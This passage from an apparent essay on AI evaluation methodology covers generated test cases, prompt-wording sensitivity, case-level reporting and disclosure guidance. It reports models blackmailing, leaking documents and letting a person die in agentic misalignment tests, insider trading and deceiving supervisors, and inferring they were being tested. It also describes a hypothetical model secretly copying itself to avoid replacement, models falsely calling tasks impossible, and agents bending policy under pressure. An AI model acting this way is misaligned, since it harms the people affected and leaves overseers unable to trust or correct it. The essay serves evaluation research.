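The result for the new scripts matters more to evaluators who generate their own cases. When the same model was tested on new cases written from the same description, its rates of the behaviour correlated with its rates in the original test at only 0.14 on average. The rates were also 11 percentage points lower on average with the new scripts.

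Adding original items as examples did not help on the final test, where it changed the correlation by −0.01. It had raised the correlation by 0.22 on the development data, and the researchers had predicted that it would help on the final test too.

The exception was agentic misalignment, a set of Anthropic behaviour tests in which a model working in a company can blackmail somebody, leak documents or let a person die. Scripts written from the description alone had the highest correlation here, 0.56, compared with 0.27 for scripts written with access to the original material. According to *Strangers to Themselves*, the scripts in the second group copied surface features of the originals, such as an inbox full of emails, but rarely recreated the pressure that led to the harmful choice. In the lethal situation, the models behaved well in nearly all of these scripts, although their rates of harmful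 action in the original reached 85%.

So two cases can look very similar and still test different things. The realism ratings in *Pressure Reveals Character* would probably not detect this problem, because an inbox without the decisive email can seem just as natural. An evaluator can check for it by running the new and original cases on the same models and comparing the rates.

### Describing a situation and acting in it

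Some behaviour evaluations only describe a scenario and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are poor evidence of how an agent would act. They identify four differences between answering and acting.

The most relevant difference for choosing a prompt is the input. In their example, the model reads in a questionnaire that a version with more safety training will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself. It is then asked whether it would. An agent in that situation would see a workspace containing messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, a file browser and a cheerful email about an upgrade. It would have to infer that the upgrade meant its own replacement, and nobody would suggest copying anything. Both inputs fit the same scenario, but they are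 very different cases.

A questionnaire also typically offers a few options, while an agent can combine tools in ways that nobody listed. The agent gets feedback and adjusts over many steps. Its software may add memory and prompt the model to plan, which changes how the model chooses its next action.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite experiments, which vary in how directly they support the argument. In one, a simple planning procedure raised success in a number game from about 7% to as much as 74%. This shows that the surrounding software can greatly change what a model is able to do, but it doesn't show whether the software changes what the model tends to do. In other, more relevant experiments, models refused harmful requests in a chat and then often carried them out as agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this evidence preliminary and regard the general question as open.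 The literature that *Strangers to Themselves* reviews is also mixed, and some studies find that a model's stated preferences predict its behaviour in particular settings.

*Strangers to Themselves* offers a cleaner comparison because its models had the complete material when they predicted their own actions. For agentic misalignment, that material ran to about 12,000 characters per condition and included every email. The predictions were still close to zero almost everywhere, and on average they fell 33 percentage points below the measured rates. When asked about AI agents in general, with the same material, the models gave estimates that were only 18 points too low. Roughly half of the error therefore seems to come from asking the model about itself, and the rest from failing to predict what any model would do.

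The lack of detail in questionnaires can't explain that error. But the measured actions also took place in a simulation, so the comparison doesn't show how well the predictions or the test would match behavior in a real workplace.

### What carries over to capability

Models' tendency to deny bad behaviour doesn't carry over to capability tests, because a high score makes a model look good. When shown the exact MMLU questions, the models overestimated their accuracy by 7 points on average. Capability evaluators also rarely ask a model how well it would do, since they can give it the problem and check the answer.

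Sensitivity to the wording of a description may also matter less in tests of capabilities. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest that varying the prompt enough can give an acceptable estimate of many capabilities, because success rates can be averaged. They consider this less useful for questionnaires about behaviour, where the answers can describe different kinds of action. If a model answers that it would report a fraud in half of the wordings and join in the fraud in the other half, the average describes neither answer.

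The problem with generated cases seems to occur here too. The new scripts for MMLU subjects had a correlation of 0.01 with accuracy on the original questions, the lowest positive value for any of the nine evaluations. Other models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.83. But the other models had answered the same 20 questions per subject, while the new scripts contained different ones, so some of the higher correlation reflects the difficulty of those particular questions rather than of the subject as a whole.

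The correlation of 0.01 doesn't prove that a subject label is useless. MMLU's answer key doesn't cover newly written questions, so a language model had to judge the answers, and its mistakes would weaken the correlation. GPT-5.5 may also have written questions that were too easy for scores to differ much between subjects. *GSM-Symbolic* avoids grading mistakes by computing each answer, which is a good reason to use that method wherever the questions allow it.

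The difference between describing a situation and putting the model in it also matters in capability tests. All three wordings of case A include the fact that `shipped_on` stays empty until an order ships, which is most of what the model needs to find the fault. An agent working in the shop's database might have to discover this by looking at the table, and might first have to notice that the empty report was a mistake. Both tasks fit the description "helps a beginner repair a query", but a model could reliably repair the query in the prompt and still fail to find the fault in the database.

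## What a report loses when it gives the scenario and omits the prompts

A reader who sees only the description "helps a beginner repair a query" can't tell whether the prompt described the data or left the model to explore the database. The percentage reported with it is also ambiguous, because very different sets of answers can have the same average.

### Two ways to score 60%

Suppose an evaluator writes ten broken queries, runs a model ten times on each, and reports "60% on database repair". The model might have repaired each query in six of its ten runs, or it might have repaired six of the queries every time and the other four never. Real results usually fall between these extremes.

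The table shows what a user can expect for a query drawn at random from the ten, assuming these success rates are the model's true chances of success.

| Outcome | Every query has a 60% chance | Six always succeed, four never do |
|---|---|---|
| One try succeeds | 60% | 60% |
| At least one of three tries succeeds | 94% | 60% |
| All three tries succeed | 22% | 60% |
| At least one of five tries succeeds | 99% | 60% |
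| All five tries succeed | 8% | 60% |

If every query has a 60% chance, a user who can recognise a correct repair should ask again. A beginner may not recognise one, because a bad repair could run without an error and still leave out some customers, as the query in case B did. A company that applies the repairs without checking them couldn't rely on this model for any of the ten queries.

If six queries always succeed and four never do, asking again doesn't help. But a user who knows which six succeed can rely on the model for those. If the four failures all involve joins, a user whose queries never use joins may have little to worry about.

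The two results also differ in how well they generalize to other queries. In the first, all the variance is between runs, so the standard error is √(0.24/100), or 4.9 points. In the second, it is all between queries, so the standard error is √(0.24/10), or 15.5 points. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) splits variance the same way to measure the reliability of agents.

Two other summary figures, pass@k and pass^k, would distinguish these results. They correspond to the "at least one" and "all" rows of the table. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that pass@k measures whether retries can turn a failure into a success, and pass^k measures whether success is reproducible. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which uses ten runs on each of 500 tasks, treats a pass^k far below pass@k as a sign that success depends heavily on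 chance.

However, an evaluator needs the case-level results to calculate either figure, so readers can't work it out from the average. Neither figure identifies the queries that fail. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves consistently, inconsistently or never. This sorting is closer to what a user needs, provided the user can also see the tasks.

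### The argument for publishing every result

The best-known argument for publishing case-level results is in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science*. The paper argues that averages make it hard to predict how a system will perform in a particular situation, and that researchers rarely release the individual results that would let others investigate.

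One example is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. The average also depended on whose faces were in the test, so using only light-skinned faces would have raised it a great deal without any change to the system.

Burnell and colleagues recommended breaking scores down by features that might affect performance, and labelling the cases so that others could do the same. They also asked evaluators to publish the result for every case, along with information about the case. They acknowledged that labelling takes work and that comparing many small groups can turn up differences due only to chance. Researchers also had reasons to withhold results, such as fear that others would find a flaw in their system. According to an analysis they cited, only 4% of papers at leading AI venues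 fully reported their results.

Burnell and colleagues named HELM as an early example of good practice, and others have followed. The leaderboards for SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun releasing logs of what agents did, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026). The OpenEval repository holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 cases. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), which introduces OpenEval, points out that evaluators have already generated these responses, so releasing them requires no new model runs, though somebody still has to convert and check the files.

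*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a common format for evaluation results and a public collection of results in that format, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Evaluators can attach a file with the prompt, answer and score for each case, but this file is optional, and most of the collection's records come from published papers and leaderboards.

### What published results leave out

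In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) carried out the most extensive check of current practice so far. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed people who produce or use evaluations to establish what should accompany a score. They then built software that combines results from *Every Eval Ever* with benchmark descriptions and flags missing items, and applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

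Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. The temperature was missing from 93.9%. Where a model's developer and an outside evaluator had both reported on the same benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them on average. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues looked for.

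For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, all the scores came from a single party. Outside checks matter because scores often differ between organisations. In 52% of the 181 groups of results where several organisations reported the same metric, the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since the threshold ignores sampling error.

These figures describe a database, so they may overstate how much the original reports omitted. If a paper gives the temperature in an appendix but the imported record doesn't include it, the software counts it as missing. But for ordinary benchmarks the check requires only the temperature and the maximum answer length, so some of the 3.5% of combinations that pass could still include no prompts.

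### Whether the cases fit the scenario, and how hard they are

One part of the bAbI benchmark is meant to test basic deduction. A typical question states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* grouped these questions by which models got them right. If the questions tested only deduction, the groups should have had little to do with which animal was the answer.

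The groups closely matched the correct answers. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Nearly all the "mouse" and "cat" questions made up the third. Some models probably favour certain animals and do well whenever one of those is correct. The grouping is a good reason to doubt that a model's score measures deduction alone, though it doesn't show how much of the score comes from this tendency. Nobody could have discovered the pattern from the description "basic deduction" and an average score.

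Case-level results also show how hard the questions are for the models tested. The same analysis measured the difficulty of each of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions by the average score on it across 72 models released after June 2024. A substantial share of the questions were very easy for these models, although MMLU-Pro was designed to be harder than MMLU. Two models can therefore have similar high scores because most of the questions no longer separate them.

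A second statistic, discrimination, is the correlation between models' scores on one question and their scores on all the others. One MMLU question had a discrimination of 0.84, so the models that did well on the rest usually got it right. Other questions had values near zero or negative. Such a value may mean that the answer key is wrong or the question is ambiguous, but the question could also be a sound test of some other ability. Somebody has to read the question to find out, which is impossible if the evaluator publishes only the scenario.

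### Whether the input gives the answer away

A prompt can contain a hint that isn't in the scenario, such as the note about `shipped_on` in case A. Burnell and colleagues describe a similar problem in a computer vision system that seemed excellent at recognising ships and horses but had learned to use the background and the watermarks that named each picture's source. A user's own photographs of horses wouldn't have those watermarks, so the system's score was a poor guide to its performance on them.

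An agent can also come across the answer while it works. Kirgis and colleagues report that in some software tests, agents looked through a project's version history and found later code that contained the fix. Readers would need a transcript to see this, because the answer wasn't in the opening prompt.

AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) report in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* that its error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark". The models could infer from this that they were being tested, and might have behaved differently as a result. Researchers noticed this only later.

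### Whether the scoring is right

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of agent transcripts and compared the problems they found with those reported by organisations such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute. They sorted the problems into three groups: the score may misrepresent what the agent can do, the ability may not carry over to real use, or the agent may do something harmful on the way to a correct result.

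Kirgis and colleagues then examined τ-Bench Airline in detail. In this benchmark, an agent acting as an airline's customer service representative talks to a simulated customer, looks things up in a database and has to follow the airline's written policy. The researchers used results from 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and began with tasks that almost no agent passed or that better agents failed more often than weaker ones. They gave two language models the prompt, the transcript, the agent's answer and the reference answer, but not the original grade, and asked whether the answer should have passed. Finally, they checked every question by hand.

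They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the reference answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and the other eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without these tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The two averages imply that agents had a pass^5 of only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, which made up half the test. Removing that half would roughly double the score even if the tasks were sound, so the increase is weak evidence of faults. The search also started from failures, so it was less likely to find tasks where a grading error let a wrong answer pass. The 40.0% is therefore a score on the 25 remaining tasks, and it may still include some undeserved passes. There is stronger evidence that the benchmark had serious faults, because another team had independently found many of the same ones.

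Scoring errors can also affect some models more than others. Kirgis and colleagues cite a bug that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, and an overly strict numerical tolerance in another benchmark that led to Claude Opus 4.5 being underestimated by 17%. A reader with only the scenario and the score would have had no reason to suspect either error.

### Whether a failure was a refusal or a misreading

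A failed attempt normally counts as evidence that a model can't do a task. The UK AI Security Institute tested how well this assumption held in its own cybersecurity capability evaluation, in which agents break into practice systems to find hidden text called a flag. Nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, attempted each of 71 tasks ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts. The institute anonymised the models as A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, with one letter for each developer.

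The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. To understand such results, staff first read a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks. They then measured the length and composition of all the transcripts, and used keywords and another language model to search some of them for particular behaviour.

About 30% of model B4's transcripts were unusually long, at around 800 messages. In these, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It typically entered this refusal into the tool for submitting flags, which marked it as an incorrect answer and prompted the model to continue. Across 710 attempts, B4 used that tool about 60,000 times. The institute concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve tasks it hadn't attempted.

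Models B1, B2 and B3 tended to give up partway. In 20% to 60% of their messages on ten unsolved tasks, they claimed that the task was impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do. They also called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the instructions required a call in every message. The AI Security Institute suggests that different instructions might have raised this rate. Its summary, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, notes that pass rates show how often agents fail but not why.

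Keyword searches can miss refusals. Dubois and colleagues investigated unexpectedly low scores on Cybench, a public set of 40 cybersecurity tasks. In some transcripts, the agent had declined a step as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. Searching for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found only a few cases because models refused in many different ways.

Misreadings can lower scores too. Kirgis and colleagues mention tests in which accuracy fell because the benchmark's instructions about when to abstain conflicted with instructions from the agent's software. An agent that followed the wrong instruction might have known the answer. The remedy in that case is a clearer prompt. A refusal might call for a different version of the model, and a real lack of ability calls for neither.

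### Whether two models can be compared case by case

Suppose two models each repair six of the ten queries every time, so both score 60%. They may succeed on the same six, or share only two successes. In the second case, someone who can use both models and check the results could get all ten queries repaired, but a reader who sees only the scores can't tell which case applies.

The same applies to comparisons between models and people. Burnell and colleagues cite an AI system that was better overall than six radiologists at detecting breast cancer but missed several cancers that all six had found. A clinic that used both the system and radiologists might therefore do better than the averages suggest.

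Case-level results also show whether two evaluators ran the same test. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared each answer's score with the official record. On one benchmark, the two runs followed the same recipe but had no examples in common, because a change in the order of the data rows had led the program to select different ones. On another, the official answers from the model Pythia were blank and scored zero, while the new run produced answers with low scores above zero. The case-level results exposed these discrepancies, though Batzner and colleagues note that the cause can't always be determined from such records.

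Without such records, conflicting scores are hard to interpret. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, which has published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8. The gap came from differences in evaluation software, and a reader who saw only one score could have ranked the model much too high or too low.

Models with the same score can also behave differently. On the remaining τ-Bench tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5. But when Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 tasks in which the simulated customer pressed for an exception to the airline's policy, they found that GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

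### What the description does better

If an evaluator instead published the ten queries with no description, a reader might notice that they all involve joins or empty values and that none involve dates. But the reader couldn't tell whether the evaluator forgot dates or never meant to cover them. The same ten queries could be a test of SQL repair, of explaining errors to beginners, or of handling a shop's records.

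The scenario description states what the result is meant to cover. In statistical terms, it names the target population, and the prompts are the sample. Readers can judge the bAbI questions a poor test of deduction only because their designers said that deduction was the aim. Reuel and colleagues make a related point about settings, which is that readers may still be unsure what a score means even if anyone could rerun the result. Policy staff told them in interviews that they had little time for technical detail, so the researchers' software includes a plain-language summary of each benchmark's subject, main caveat and intended use.

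A description is a poor basis for predicting results. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models predicted their own results considerably better from the exact items than from a description. Readers need the description to judge whether an evaluation is relevant to them, and the cases to judge whether it matches that description.

### Examples that mislead

An evaluator who can't publish everything may print a few examples instead. In the first version of the 60% result, each of the ten queries has six successful runs and four failed ones. The evaluator could make the model seem to repair everything by printing one genuine success for each query, or make it look useless by printing one genuine failure for each.

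Examples can show that something happens, such as an agent finding the answer in a project's history, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading transcripts to get ideas, but warn that this isn't rigorous evidence until someone counts the behaviour systematically. They suggest choosing transcripts at random or deliberately including passes, failures and different lengths.

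The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that it didn't sample transcripts in a way that could put limits on how common each problem was. At that stage it also read only failed attempts, which is a sensible way to look for refusals and bugs but would miss undeserved successes. The 30% figure for model B4 is more reliable because it came from measuring the length of every transcript.

Language models can read far more transcripts than people can, but they make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still read transcripts competently. This is plausible for open refusals but less convincing for subtle faults, where the judge that Petrova and Burden used agreed poorly with people. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking the model's labels against human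 labels, on transcripts that were not used to write the instructions.

When an evaluator prints a selection of transcripts, readers need to know how it was chosen. By the same calculation used earlier for bad wordings, 59 transcripts with no refusals would put the refusal rate below 5% with 95% confidence, but only if the evaluator drew them at random.

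## Withheld prompts and official guidance on disclosure

Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to publish only a few of their prompts, or none. The content may be dangerous, the prompts may leak into the training data of later models, or developers may fit their models to a test they know. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from ISED, Canada's industry department, recommends openness by default but makes exceptions for all three cases.

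### Dangerous content

An evaluator measuring whether a model could help somebody build a weapon may need detailed questions and answers about building one. Publishing them would give the same help to anyone who read them. Sometimes only the answers are dangerous, and the evaluator can release the questions without them.

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. Describing the scenario reveals little, because everybody knows that people try to get weapons instructions out of models, but publishing wording that works lets others copy it. ISED therefore advises evaluators to keep such prompts from the public and share them securely with those who can act on them, such as the model's developer or a government institute.

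This reason applies to fewer evaluations than the other reasons do. Nobody could do harm with the two broken database queries, and even a weapons test may contain harmless questions about ordinary laboratory work. An evaluator who withholds a whole test because of its content should be able to say roughly how much of it is dangerous.

### Leakage into training data

Developers train models on large amounts of public text, so a published test can end up in the training data. A model may then reproduce a memorized answer instead of solving the problem, and its score no longer predicts how well it will do on new cases. Some evaluators add a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find the test and remove it from their training data. This fails if a developer doesn't filter for the marker or if somebody copies the questions without it.

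ISED proposes publishing only part of a test and comparing each model's scores on the two parts. If the evaluator divided the cases at random, a higher score on the published part suggests leakage. But small tests can only detect large effects. If each part has 200 cases and a model's true score is 60% on both, the difference between its measured scores has a standard error of 4.9 points. Leakage would have to raise the published score by about 10 points before the evaluator could distinguish it from chance.

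How much to withhold is unsettled. ISED thinks that withholding cases would reduce the risk substantially only if the proportion were large, because developers can use the published cases to generate many similar ones and train on those.

### Fitting models to known tests

Even if a test's questions never leak, a developer who knows its subject, format and style can deliberately generate similar ones and train a model on them to do well on the test. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI says that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Scale builds private tests, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but other evidence supports it. Habba and colleagues found that Mistral usually scored higher with MMLU's original prompts than with most variants. Fitting to the test could explain this, but so could leakage, or the original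 prompts may simply be clearer.

The Aithos Foundation, which researches the reliability of AI decisions, compared a published behaviour evaluation prompt with rewordings of it. In the original scenario, by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, GPT-4 was willing to trade on inside information and deceive its supervisors under pressure. The correct response is to refuse.

Aithos generated 200 variants meant to be equivalent to the original. Fifty were much shorter, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. Each model responded 100 times to every variant and to the original, for a total of 20,100 responses per model. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the model helped with insider trading.

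| Model | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Zero for all variants |
| Llama 2 | Rose as prompts approached the original's length and stayed high for much longer ones; the original didn't stand out |
| Claude Haiku 3 (Mistral, Mistral 3 and Qwen 2 were similar) | Highest for the original and variants of similar length, lower for much shorter and much longer ones |
| Qwen 3 | 0% for much shorter variants, about 30% for slightly shorter ones |
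| Llama 3.3 | Over 85% for the original, 1% for shorter variants |

Aithos concludes that publication may have created a blind spot around the original text in Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3. With 100 runs, a rate of 85% has a standard error of under 4 points, so chance can't explain the gap in Llama 3.3. But training a model to pass this test would normally make it refuse more often on the published prompt, and these models refused less. Aithos acknowledges this and doesn't settle on a cause.

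Length is one of several other explanations, since both models also had raised violation rates on unpublished variants about as long as the original. Content is another, because a much shorter prompt has to leave something out. If it omits some of the pressure that led GPT-4 to trade, it is an easier case and not a rewording.

The original may also have been unusually effective from the start. If the text was refined until GPT-4 misbehaved, most rewordings would be less effective, for the same reason that a prompt picked for its high score tends to do worse on new cases. Results from Claude Haiku 3 somewhat support these alternatives. According to Anthropic, the model's training data ends in August 2023, three months before the scenario appeared, yet the model's violation rate also peaked near the original. The text could still have entered a later stage of training, but the pattern doesn't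 seem to require leakage.

A better test of the effect of publication would start with twenty new scenarios, publish ten chosen at random, and compare models trained before and after publication. The Aithos results are still a strong argument against relying on one well-known prompt, because Llama 3.3 broke the rule in most runs with the original prompt but almost never with the shorter variants.

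Keeping prompts private doesn't rule out fitting to the test either. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true score of 60%, to a private test of 500 cases and keeps the one that scores best. Luck alone could put that version's score up to about 4 points too high, even though the developer never saw a question. The evaluator can prevent most of this by limiting the number of submissions. Prompts can also leak during testing, because an evaluator who runs a model on the developer's servers has to send every prompt there.

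### What evaluators can release instead

Random samples of prompts and answers give readers a lot of information for the number of test cases they reveal. The EU's voluntary 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers who sign its safety chapter to give the European Commission's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. The public may never see these samples, because they go to the regulator.

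Five samples are usually enough to catch a widespread problem. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity evaluation, about 30% of one model's transcripts consisted almost entirely of refusals. Five random transcripts would have had an 83% chance of including one of these. A fault that affects 5% of transcripts would show up only 23% of the time. If all five samples look sound, the true share of faulty transcripts could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. But if the evaluator put every case into one template, the regulator can see that template from a single sample.

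When real cases are too dangerous to show, ISED suggests that the evaluator write synthetic examples that resemble them. These show readers the format, the style and roughly what the model has to do. But readers can't check the resemblance, and even a careful imitation may lack what made the original difficult, as some of the scripts in *Strangers to Themselves* did. The evaluator could provide some evidence of resemblance by running the same models on both sets and publishing both scores. If the models do much better on the synthetic examples, the examples are too easy.

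Metadata, or information about the cases, can be more useful than examples. For the database test, an evaluator could state that it has 1,000 queries with one to six tables, that two engineers wrote them from a list of twenty faults, and that all use one template. A reader could then calculate a standard error, notice that the test doesn't cover other templates, and check whether the list of faults includes dates. However, the reader couldn't discover from this metadata that half of the reference answers were wrong.

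Scale, for example, developed the DualChem benchmark with a NIST centre and keeps its 600 questions private. The questions cover chemistry that could serve good or bad purposes. According to FedScoop, experts curated the questions, reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them, and the best models were roughly 67% accurate. If each question is scored as right or wrong, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. Readers can't tell from this information how the questions were worded or whether different wording would have changed the score.

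A held-out set shows readers how a model does on cases it probably hasn't trained on, as long as someone independent keeps them. In July, NIST (2026) launched a voluntary program that tests models on private data in a closed environment. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, experts can submit their own datasets and learn how leading models perform on them. Developers can submit models to compare them with others. The program began with models that process both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Keeping a set private doesn't show that its questions are good, so readers depend on whoever checked them.

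Trusted reviewers with full access can check almost everything. They can read each prompt, look for hints and wrong reference answers, and rerun part of the test in other wordings. The public must then rely on what the reviewers report, and needs to know who they are, who paid them and what they examined. ISED distinguishes three audiences with different needs: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers, who may need details of a model's weaknesses to fix them.

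That last kind of access conflicts with the aim of keeping developers from fitting models to a test. Once a developer has the prompts that made a model fail, it can train the model to handle those prompts and little else. The evaluator then needs new wordings and new cases to check whether the fix works more generally. Aithos recommends withholding whole families of equivalent prompts, which would allow this check.

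### What the guidance asks for

The US guidance on benchmarks, NIST's AI 800-2, still seems to be a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31, including on which of the draft's practices were established and which were only emerging. The international network's guide of July 2026 still refers readers to the initial draft. In November, NIST released a different draft for comment, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra help that a person gets from AI.

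The table compares AI 800-2, as Princeton University's comment describes it, with the international network's guide and the Canadian post.

| Guidance | Wordings per case | Runs per case | Uncertainty | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 draft, in Princeton University's account | Discusses sensitivity to prompts; no number mentioned | A choice that balances cost against uncertainty | Chance in the model's answers and in the choice of cases | Consider publishing case-level results; releasing transcripts is an emerging practice |
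| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | No number | Several, depending on budget; no number | Standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals | Keep full logs of prompts and answers, with the templates and settings |
| ISED | No number, but describe the language and writing style | No number | Confidence intervals for almost all evaluations | As much as is safe, including settings, grading instructions and conflicts of interest |

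The network tells evaluators to keep full logs, which is different from publishing them. If the evaluator agrees, others can still use an unpublished log to investigate an odd score later. The network also recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce leakage, so its advice is compatible with letting reviewers see more than the public does.

The EU Code is stricter about the quality of evaluations than about publication. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the Code's Appendix 3 requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that results hold under real conditions, which is hard to demonstrate with one wording that no real user would type. But the five-sample rule concerns how many answers the regulator sees, so a developer could meet it with five answers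 to prompts built from the same template.

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025 for chemical and biological evaluations, lists what a developer's published report should contain, including an example question, an account of the grading, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the score. Such a report would be much more informative than a bare percentage, but a developer could meet these criteria after testing every question in only one wording.

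The number of wordings needed varies so much between evaluations that there is good reason not to set one number for all of them. ISED also warns that overly rigid rules can encourage gaming. If a rule required ten wordings, an evaluator could meet it with ten nearly identical ones.

It would be easier to justify a rule asking evaluators to state how many wordings they used, who wrote them, and the lowest and highest scores they found. In most evaluations, the reasons for secrecy don't apply to this information. For example, an attacker couldn't exploit the fact that an evaluation used one template for all 1,000 cases, and a developer couldn't train a model on it.

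### What the recommended intervals leave out

The usual confidence interval ignores prompt wording, so reporting one doesn't fill this gap. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%, and describes this as the range to expect with a different set of similar questions. If all the questions share a template, and a typical template shifts the score by 4 points as in the 1,000-call example, an interval that also covers other templates would be about 22 points wide instead of 15.

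Princeton's comment quotes a caveat in the NIST draft that an analysis "may not statistically account for factors such as prompt format". The researchers think NIST should also have evaluators vary the prompts systematically and report how much performance changes. Readers could then see whether the uncertainty interval leaves out a large amount of variation due to prompts. This costs more, but an evaluator with little money could vary the prompts for a random subset of the cases.

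ISED warns against ranking a model with 83 correct answers out of 100 below one with 87, because their intervals overlap. That is sound advice for 100 questions, but checking for overlap can be too cautious when both models answer the same questions. With 1,000 questions and scores of 830 and 870, the intervals still overlap slightly. If the better model got everything right that the other did, plus 40 more, the difference would be far too large to attribute to chance. Readers need the case-level results to check this, so withholding them also makes comparisons less precise.

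The Princeton researchers also disagree with NIST about repeat runs. In NIST's draft, evaluators adjust the number of runs to balance precision against cost, while the Princeton researchers want repeat runs to be a basic requirement. Which approach is right depends on the claim. Repeat runs add little to an average over many cases, but one run per task provides no evidence that an agent is consistent, however many tasks there are.

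### Microsoft's rule of three to five wordings

Microsoft does recommend a specific number of wordings, three to five for each scenario, in *Build a prompt set and assertions for an eval*, a guide for teams that test AI products. It counts three rewordings of one request as one prompt, and advises teams to start a new scenario whenever the context changes, for example because the audience is different, more is at stake, information is missing or the sources conflict. Microsoft's "scenario" is therefore more specific than an abstract scenario, and closer to a case.

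The rule prevents a team from mistaking 300 rewordings of ten requests for 300 tests. As arithmetic, it is slightly too harsh. With the invented variances from the 1,000-call example, a single answer has a variance of 0.22. The average of three answers to three wordings of one case has a variance of

$$0.04 + 0.06 + \frac{0.02 + 0.10}{3} = 0.14$$

Three wordings therefore count as about 1.6 answers from separate scenarios (0.22/0.14). Three runs of a single wording would already count as 1.4, so most of the gain comes from having more answers rather than from varying the wording.

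Microsoft also advises teams to take prompts from support tickets, usage logs and research sessions, and to avoid tidy ones written by their own staff. The source of the prompts may matter more than their exact number, since prompts written by one engineer tend to have similar wording. Before publishing real users' messages, a team would have to remove personal details, which can change the wording.

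Three to five wordings are a sensible minimum for estimating typical performance across many scenarios, but finding a bad wording of a particular request can take dozens.
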